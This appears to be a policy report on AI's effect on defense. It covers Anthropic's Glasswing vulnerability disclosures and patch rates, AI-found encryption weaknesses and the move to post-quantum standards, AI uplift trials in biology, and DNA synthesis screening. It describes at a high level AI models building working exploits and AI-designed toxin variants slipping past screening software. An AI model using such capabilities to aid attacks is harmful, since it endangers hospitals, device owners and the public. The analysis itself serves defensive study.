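The Mythos timeline only partly supports that side. Anthropic's restraint kept one model from the public, but it couldn't delay GPT-5.5, which OpenAI must have been developing already. Z.ai matched the exploit results within five months, even though it presumably had little chance to copy Mythos Preview. It could, however, have learned from other American models. Anthropic's delay gave more time to the defenders it had chosen to help, but slowing other developers would require OpenAI and Z.ai to show restraint too.

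Supporters of open models draw a third conclusion, that wide availability is a defense. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the intrusion by OpenAI's models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both are probably right about the organizations they have in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack. A small hospital with the same free model would still need someone to run it and time to install the fixes it suggested.

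## Computer security: fixing software flaws and replacing encryption

People who defend computer systems have recently made two attempts to prepare for a new capability before attackers could use it. In 2026, software companies used AI to find and fix flaws in the months before criminals had models that could exploit them. About ten years ago, cryptographers began replacing the encryption that protects the internet because they expected quantum computers to break it one day. In both cases, the hardest work comes last, when thousands of separate organizations have to change their own computers.

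### How a flaw gets fixed

Project Glasswing gave defenders including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026). Anthropic also promised up to $100 million of free use, and $4 million in donations to groups that support open-source software, which is code that anyone can read and reuse. Banks, hospitals and phone companies depend on such code, but the people who maintain it are often volunteers. Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, thought the transition would be the most dangerous period, because attackers might gain an advantage while everyone else was adjusting.

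Finding a flaw can be the quickest part of fixing it. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported a memory flaw in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites after only 20 minutes. A researcher at Anthropic then reproduced the flaw on a separate virtual machine, and two colleagues confirmed it before the team told Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

After a flaw has been checked, the finder discloses it privately to the maintainers. By convention, the finder then waits 90 days before publishing it or, if a patch comes out sooner, until about 45 days after the patch. The maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and users then have to install the patch.

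On November 2, Anthropic (2026) published its totals for open-source software over the previous year.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models suggested a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376, of which 6,009 were real |
| Anthropic or one of the firms reported it to the maintainers | 5,087, including 3,225 that went out without an outside check |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
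| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |
| Users installed the patch | Unknown |

The patching problem was already visible in May, when maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The company noted that most of the 90-day windows were still open and that it had probably missed some patches. But it also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws were still unreported.

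Both patching and reporting have sped up since May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws of all severities as of May, of which 97 (6%) had been patched. By November, maintainers had patched more than six times as many flaws, but the number of reports had tripled, so the share patched had risen only to 12%. Patched flaws rose from 421 in early September to 629 in early November. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take more than three years, though some of those reports are probably mistaken and will never need a patch.

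### Why the published success rates differ so much

In November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck called the program's results "a staggering failure" because Anthropic had 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes. His report, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), takes the figure of 217 from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists flaws the company has reported or plans to report. The estimated share of flaws that maintainers have fixed depends heavily on which total one divides by and which count of fixes one trusts.

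| Total | Share fixed, using the ledger's 217 | Share fixed, using Anthropic's 629 patches |
|---|---|---|
| All 37,966 possible flaws | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| The 5,276 valid entries in the ledger | 4.1% | 11.9% |
| The 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The first row counts every crash or guess a model produced, before anyone checked it. Maintainers have never seen most of these, so the 0.6% figure mainly reflects how few findings Anthropic has been able to check and pass on. It is a fair measure of the whole process, though not of the maintainers' work.

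For the second row, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 entries that Anthropic withdrew leaves 5,276. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these, had received but not fixed 4,866, and had not yet heard about 193. "Valid" here means little more than that Anthropic still stands by the entry, since it sent many of these reports without an outside check. The third row is the best guide to what happens after someone reports a flaw, because it leaves out flaws that the maintainers don't know about.

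The two counts of fixes are harder to reconcile. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed the same gap in September, when Anthropic counted 421 patches on its dashboard and 202 in its ledger, and he suspected careless record-keeping. Another likely reason is that Anthropic hides most details of a flaw until the disclosure window closes, which may be weeks after the patch. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the main public catalog of software flaws (CVEs) to Anthropic, which also suggests that the ledger's count of 217 is too low, because an entry usually appears around the time of a fix. Garrity wrote that maintainers had fixed only 15 more flaws between September and November, but the dashboard count rose by 208.

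### Companies that fix their own code

Patching goes much faster when the owner of the code has paid staff. Mozilla's engineers found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as they had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies using Claude Security, a tool that scans a firm's own code and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview that was already on general sale. By the end of those three weeks, in May, maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

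Anthropic attributes the difference to who fixes the flaws. A company can tell its own engineers to fix its software, while an outsider who finds a flaw in open-source software has to persuade a volunteer to fix it. Firefox is open source but has a paid security team, so having such a team seems to matter more than whether the code is public. The comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't publish how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many others the companies had found but not fixed.

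Customers may still have to test and install a patch after the software's owner releases it. Firefox updates itself on most computers, but hospital technicians may have to test each update on a machine that patients are using. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its monthly batches to keep growing. According to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine, the credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

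Fixes reach devices even more slowly. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, and built an attack that would have let a criminal set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers patched the flaw, but a device that uses wolfSSL stays vulnerable until its manufacturer adds the new version and its owner installs the update. Some manufacturers stop issuing updates after a few years.

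### Whether the reports are any good

Maintainers disagree about how useful the reports are. Anton Arapov, of the company behind the encryption library OpenSSL, called AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling" but said Anthropic's were as good as people's reports and sometimes better. He particularly liked reports that included a working attack, because an engineer can confirm the flaw immediately. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes him and describes a test in which professional testers examined 97 findings the model had rated serious. Anthropic judged 85 good enough to report, while 11 were real but already known and one was wrong.

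Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had a much worse experience. He received 45 reports from Anthropic, 34 of which were public by early November. He had judged 25 of those 34, rejecting 19 (76%) as not being vulnerabilities and confirming six as minor. Although Stenberg closed curl's program of paid rewards in January because of worthless AI-generated reports, he later came to see AI as a valuable tool for finding flaws.

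Both accounts can be accurate. The security firms mainly check whether a bug is real, while maintainers also consider whether an attacker could reach it, whether it is new, and whether the project ever promised that the program would be safe in that situation. Anthropic's accuracy rate of 94.2% is based on the firms' standard. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers won't fix. Claude also tends to overstate how serious bugs are. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

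Garrity's argument about duplicates is weaker. He thinks they rose from two to well over a thousand because Anthropic held on to flaws until other people found them. He did find 18 cases in which maintainers patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. But in its ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" to mean a second copy of one of its own findings, and it says it removed many such copies in November. Most of the rise therefore came from the models reporting the same bug twice, which is wasteful but a different problem from late reporting.

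The strongest complaint is about the labor of handling reports. In an article for Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenSSL contributor wrote that the project used to get about nine security reports and inquiries a month and now gets as many as 70. Slightly more than 400 reports over a year led to 43 published flaws. If each report took an engineer one day, 70 a month would keep more than three people busy full-time, and they would spend about nine-tenths of their time on reports that don't lead to a published flaw. It can also take longer to prove that a reported bug can't be exploited than to confirm that it can.

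In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers a free scanner that sends them unchecked findings. This avoids the staff shortage at the security firms but shifts the checking to maintainers, who are also short-staffed. However, the service is voluntary, and Anthropic recommends it only to teams that can already keep up with confirmed serious reports. Anthropic also sets no 90-day deadline for findings it hasn't confirmed.

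### Whether attackers are exploiting more flaws

VulnCheck also tracks which flaws attackers use. By November 9, it knew of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws it had traced to Anthropic. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, software for publishing websites and newsletters, that let outsiders read a site's database. VulnCheck concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

Two in 442 is about 0.5%, lower than the roughly one or two in every hundred published flaws that attackers have been known to use in recent years. But Anthropic keeps these flaws secret until maintainers have had time to patch them, so a successful program would also produce a low number. We can infer even less from it about flaws that criminals find with their own models, since those don't appear in Anthropic's ledger.

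The evidence is clearer that people are finding more flaws. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new catalog entries in 2026 by early November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. Anthropic accounts for only about 0.5% of the 2026 total, and many of the researchers behind the rest also use AI. Each entry gives attackers another published weakness to try on anyone who hasn't installed the fix, though more entries don't necessarily mean more break-ins.

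Attackers also need less time to exploit a flaw once they learn about it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack. In an open-source project, the patch is such a clue because anyone can compare the old and new code. The old convention of publishing details 45 days after a patch relied on most attackers needing those details.

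In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, published an open letter predicting a growing number of increasingly complicated attacks in the months ahead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," they wrote (quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Several of the signatories sell security products, and three months is too short to test the prediction. The 2026 figures on exploited flaws don't yet show the large increase that the companies expected.

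### Gold Eagle and the industry coalitions

In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a program to collect reports of software flaws and get them fixed faster. Infosecurity Magazine describes plans for a "vulnerability clearinghouse" that would serve open-source software and the companies that run essential services. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, would take part, along with the Treasury, the Defense Department and private firms. A clearinghouse could greatly reduce duplicate reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that the project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were finding the same flaws with the same tools.

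Technology companies and industry groups announced at least five projects of their own between May and July.

| Project | Who started it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Fixes the versions of open-source programs that large customers already run, with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers |
| Athena | Chainguard, with banks and technology firms | Pools flaws that members find and gives members private, patched versions |
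| Akrites | The Linux Foundation | Provides a shared response team and a common process for reporting flaws to maintainers |
| OSERA | A foundation for open-source software in finance | Helps financial firms to deal with flaws in the open-source software they use |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia | Brings AI into the work of finding and fixing flaws |

Athena's members had submitted more than 40,000 flaws by early July, so the coalitions are working on a larger scale than Glasswing's open-source program. But they help paying customers and members first. A bank in Athena can install a private patch before the public hears about the flaw, while a town's water company, which may run the same program, has to wait. IBM has offered one version of Lightwell free to 185 universities and 100 nonprofit groups. A government clearinghouse has more reason than a software vendor to help the water company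 early, but it would also hold a list of thousands of unpatched flaws that hostile spy agencies would want to steal.

### Who gains from AI that finds flaws

Duplicate reports are a nuisance to Torvalds, but they are good news for defenders, because if two researchers with similar tools keep finding the same flaws, a criminal with a similar tool will probably find many of them too. Patching those flaws leaves the criminal fewer to exploit. Suppose a defender and an attacker each find 100 flaws in a program, and 60 are on both lists. If the maintainers patch everything the defender found, the attacker is left with 40. If they patch only 12% of the defender's list, the attacker still has about 93.

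AI could therefore favor defenders in the long run, because companies can scan their code before release and leave attackers fewer flaws to find. The 2026 figures show that the transition is going less well. A company like Mozilla, which owns its code, employs engineers and can update its users automatically, is probably safer than it was a year ago. An organization that runs old software on devices it can't easily update is probably in more danger, since cheaper models can attack flaws it hasn't fixed. The difference in patching between these two kinds of organization now matters at least as much as any difference between the attackers' models and the defenders'.

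### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Two computers that have never communicated before can use public-key encryption to agree on a secret key while others listen. They can also sign messages to prove who sent them. Both depend on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly recover the primes from their product, and could also break the other main type of public-key encryption, which uses elliptic curves.

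No such computer exists even now, but cryptographers had two reasons to begin early. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later (called "harvest now, decrypt later"). Replacing encryption is also slow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US encryption standards, estimates that deploying new algorithms throughout the technology sector could take 10 to 20 years, according to Fakti's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*.

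The cryptographer Michele Mosca put these reasons into a simple rule. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in z years. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will get out. For example, if a medical record must stay private for 25 years and the health service needs 15 years to change its systems, the record is safe only if the old encryption lasts another 40 years. By that standard, NIST was already late when it began looking for replacements in 2016. It finished the first three standards in August 2024, after an eight-year effort (NIST 2024). Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The third, SLH-DSA, signs messages by a different method.

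These standards became useful sooner than planned, and for a different reason. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies didn't say which algorithms were weak or how they found the weaknesses. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new standards don't share these weaknesses. They told the US government before the announcement, and are now moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

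Cryptographers developed new encryption standards to withstand quantum computers, but the standards can also protect against a newer danger, which is that AI could find an algorithm that breaks current public-key encryption. Few defenses cover a whole category of harm this well. A hospital that has moved to the new standards is protected against both kinds of attack, as long as the algorithm works only on the mathematics behind the old encryption.

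### The attack on lattices

The new standards could have had the weakness instead. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice encryption, written by an internal Claude model. One describes a quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes encryption faster. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, had studied the results for two weeks. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack matters mainly because of how the work it requires grows with n, the size of each component of a structured lattice. Experts had expected the work of breaking the encryption to grow roughly exponentially, as 2^n does. With the new attack, it grows more like n^(log n). If we ignore constants and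 take logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the expected work from 2^256 to 2^512, but the work of the new attack only from 2^64 to 2^81.

Those constants are so large that nobody can use the attack. CIRG estimates that even against the smallest version of the standards, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. That number has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The best older attacks would also take impossibly long, but far less time than this one. The standards keep n fixed at 256 and become stronger by adding more components, so the attack's better growth rate doesn't apply directly to them.

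CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, though it doesn't know whether any improvement will affect real systems. Anthropic's confidence in structured lattices has fallen somewhat. However, its confidence in unstructured ones has risen because the other three papers supported them, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. CIRG advises organizations to keep replacing their old encryption, since breaking it would take a far smaller quantum computer than this attack requires.

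CIRG also recommends safeguards in case an encryption method fails. Organizations can use hybrids, which combine two methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each method had a 10% chance of failing within 20 years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. They can also design systems so that technicians can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything, which cryptographers call agility. CIRG wants NIST to approve more algorithms with varied designs, even if they are slower.

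In July, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the weakness didn't affect any system in use. The attack was easy to confirm because anyone could run the code and see that it recovered secret keys. The researchers also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher, but that attack was harder to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, points out that even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to make sure it proves the right statement. Cryptographers, like software maintainers, may therefore receive more AI findings than there are experts to interpret.

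### Warning people without helping attackers

People had to act on the December announcement with very little information. OpenAI and Anthropic would have helped attackers by publishing their methods, but without those methods outsiders can't judge how urgent the problem is. In the days before the lattice papers, a similar lack of information fed rumors that AI had broken encryption. The rumors spread for most of a week before Anthropic published its results, which had no practical use, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi blamed the company for an "uncontrolled fear cycle".

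Mallory Knodel argued on December 3 that there was plenty of time. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026), she wrote that cryptography is "designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence" and that cryptographers had prepared for this sort of news. Her view of the lattice attack holds up well, but her confidence about time looks less justified after the announcement two days later. Two companies found the weaknesses separately within months, so a third developer, perhaps one that would keep them secret, may find them soon.

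AI is also bringing a quantum attack on the old encryption closer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that a paper in late November described how AI had helped to improve the efficiency of a future quantum attack on RSA-2048, a widely used form of that encryption. In Mosca's rule, both developments reduce z, the time until someone can break the old encryption. Defenders can do little about x, so they have to reduce y, the time they take to replace it.

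### How long the change will take

Governments and companies have set very different deadlines.

| Who | Deadline for the new encryption |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2027 |
| New equipment for US national security systems | From January 1, 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| The most important US federal systems | End of 2030 for agreeing on keys, end of 2031 for signatures |
| Other US federal systems | 2035 |
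| Large organizations in Britain | A plan by 2028, completion by 2035 |

The federal dates come from a June 2026 memo that MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* summarizes. It makes sense for agencies to deal with keys before signatures, because an attacker who records a message today can read it once the old encryption is broken, but can't use a forged signature to get into a system that has already stopped accepting old signatures. In December, NIST promised a faster schedule for retiring the old algorithms but gave no new dates.

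Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reports that 73% of the human traffic through its network already has the new protection. Browser makers and a few large internet companies did this with updates that most people never noticed. The remaining work is harder because many programs and devices contain their own encryption, and somebody has to find and change each one. The White House estimated in 2024 that the change would cost the federal government about $7.1 billion by 2035, excluding national security systems.

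Encryption normally favors the defender heavily. Using it takes very little computation, while breaking a good algorithm would take more computing power than the world has. A single better standard can also protect billions of people, whereas maintainers have to patch software flaws one at a time. AI threatens this advantage by finding shortcuts in the mathematics, but it also helps cryptographers find weak algorithms before people rely on them. Because the search for replacements started early, defenders had tested algorithms to switch to in December 2026. Otherwise, they would have been starting a search that took eight years the first time.

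The new standards can't protect messages that attackers have already recorded, and they can't help devices that are unable to run them. On December 2 the National Security Agency warned that the code a device uses to check its own updates may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* adds that owners may have to replace the hardware. A water company that buys a pump controller with the old encryption this year may still be using it in 2040.

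## Engineered disease: screening, detection and protection

Dario Amodei relies more on controlling AI models in biology than in computer security. One reason is that software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, while doctors can't immunize people against a new disease nearly that fast. But experts disagree about how much AI has added to the danger of engineered disease so far. In the largest experiment on the question, AI helped less than most of them had expected.

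### How much AI helps a beginner

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, four hours a day, everyone worked without a teacher on tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they worked with was harmless.

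Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. It did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people or helped them considerably. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

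The trial is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, so they avoided some obstacles that a real attacker would face.

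The models are also old by now. Participants started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3, all without their safety filters. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the study.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records to find where they had gone wrong. One step required only planning, which a language model should be good at. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with getting it right, but many of them had requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) went on to succeed at the bench. Those 12 may have been the most able participants, so 41% is probably too high for beginners in general. Still, bad advice, as well as inexperience,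 evidently held people back, and the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested no longer made several of the mistakes. A new trial is needed to show how much improved advice would help.

Beginners gain much more from AI when the work is entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy rose a little over threefold.

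Biologists call skill that comes only from laboratory work "tacit knowledge", and many have counted on amateurs' lack of it as a safeguard. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on that safeguard in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Machines may also come to supply some of the skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan experiments and run the instruments. People still had to build the laboratory, restock it and deal with breakdowns, and the study doesn't show that a beginner could do anything dangerous with it.

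Before the results of the Cambridge trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts for the share of beginners who would complete the core tasks.

| Who predicted | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
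| All 77 participants | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| What happened | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. After seeing the results, participants expected 7% to succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

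### What developers say about their newest models

The developers consider their 2026 models more dangerous than the trial alone would suggest. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic had made the same distinction for Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol at its "High" level for biology, according to the system card that the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That level also concerns help for beginners with known threats.

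These assessments don't contradict the trial, because they measure something different. OpenAI's definition compares a model with the tools people had in 2021, while the trial compared AI with the internet of 2025. The companies also take precautions when they can't rule out a danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial.

Outsiders can check only some of this. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model was highly capable but showed no clear jump in biology over earlier ones. SecureBio also found that an early version had weaker built-in refusals, which OpenAI corrected before release. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic provide new tests, larger trials with people and independent risk assessments. Those recommendations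 seem reasonable, since the most important judgment, whether a model can stand in for an expert, currently rests mostly with the company that sells it.

Some biologists worry less about chatbots than about specialized models trained directly on genetic data. Drew Endy of Stanford University thought that today's chatbots had a relatively limited effect on the risk, but that biological models could change this as they develop, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used its models for biological work that might have aided weapons, and said it had banned accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Some of the requests apparently came from experienced staff at state laboratories.

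### Estimates of the yearly risk

For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters how likely it was that an attack or laboratory accident would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. That death toll is a hundredth of the UN paper's threshold for a global catastrophe.

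| Situation | Median expert's estimate for one year | Chance over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI reaches the listed abilities | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI has the abilities, without new precautions | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI has the abilities, with safeguards on models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% | 4% |

On these figures, two precautions would remove most of the added risk. But the experts had little evidence to draw on, because no epidemic of this size has a proven human cause, and they had to assume the safeguards worked.

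One of the listed abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants expected this only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it in April 2025, but a few months later it was among the models that made no detectable difference to beginners' laboratory work. The experts had therefore underestimated how soon AI would reach this score and overestimated what such scores would mean in practice. After learning the trial's results, forecasters in the later survey lowered their median estimate for 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without.

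### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order the DNA they need from companies that make it chemically. A company can compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and hold the order if either check raises concern. The software can flag only sequences that resemble an entry on the list, so this method depends on knowing the danger in advance.

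Governments took a long time to require nucleic acid screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. Private groups wrote screening software within a few years, but for about two decades companies could choose whether to use it.

That changed on November 5, 2026, when the White House issued a policy for anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that NIST has tested and report suspicious ones. New benchtop machines must not run jobs that the software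 hasn't approved. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus experiment.

It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories and companies, and a later president could revise it. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to pass a law covering the whole market. Some of the companies that would have to comply agree, because firms that do the checks now compete with firms that save money by skipping them. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law in an open letter, which FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins,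 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers would adopt American rules even without a treaty, to keep their American customers.

Screening costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. The software is available for free, so most of the expense is paying specialists to investigate flagged orders. But the new policy gives NIST a lot of work without guaranteeing the money, which worries Endy, who is quoted in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, also quoted there, welcomes the policy but expects a heavy workload for biosafety officers.

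In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set three goals for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want outsiders to be unable to tell which suppliers might miss something, because partial coverage deters people better if they risk being reported to the FBI on every attempt.

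### The toxins that passed, and the patch

AI can weaken screening by designing proteins that look unfamiliar. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this with four companies that make DNA in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that they used AI to design more than 75,000 altered versions of hazardous proteins and ran them through the screening software. Microsoft, where some of the researchers worked, says that thousands got through undetected.

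The researchers then helped the software's makers update it. In a second trial, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to Donlon, who covered the study for an engineering news site. Nobody had made the proteins, so it isn't known how many would have worked.

Defenders caught up because they found the weakness themselves and could fix it centrally. A few software makers updated their tools, and their customers were better protected without having to redesign anything. But the 97% figure applies only to the designs tested, and future AI tools may produce designs that look less familiar. NTI wants NIST to routinely include AI-designed sequences in its tests of the software.

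### Noticing an outbreak early

If screening fails, the next chance to detect an engineered disease comes when people fall ill or, better, shortly before. Infected people shed genetic material into sewage, often before they see a doctor. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, although no one had reported a case of paralysis. Health officials then offered children in the city an extra dose of vaccine.

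Most wastewater programs look for a short list of known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so analysts can spot a new pathogen that is becoming more common. It is far less sensitive than testing for known pathogens, because human viruses make up a tiny part of the genetic material in sewage, and deep sequencing can cost thousands of dollars per sample. A few American research groups run it in several cities, but no country runs it nationwide.

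Clinics cover fewer people than sewage monitoring does but collect more information about each one. Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in late December 2019, and Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus about two weeks later. St Thomas' Hospital in London has shown that sequencing samples from patients' lungs can identify most infections within a working day, without doctors having to guess the cause first. Few hospitals can do this yet, partly because doctors rarely need it to treat an individual patient.

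Earlier detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of 10,000 gains about 17 days. The US wastewater program has cost roughly $125 million a year, or less than 40 cents per resident, and officials built most of it in about two years during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting its budget to $25 million. Early detection helps only if someone has the authority and the means to respond.

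### Masks and clean indoor air

Masks are among the quickest responses to an airborne disease if they are already stockpiled. In March 2020 the US government had about 42 million masks in its stockpile, some 12 million of them N95 respirators, and thought that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. Factories needed months to catch up. A reusable respirator with replaceable filters costs perhaps $30, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion. These respirators would keep nurses, truck drivers and power plant crews at work through the first months of a pandemic. Few governments have close to 50 million of them.

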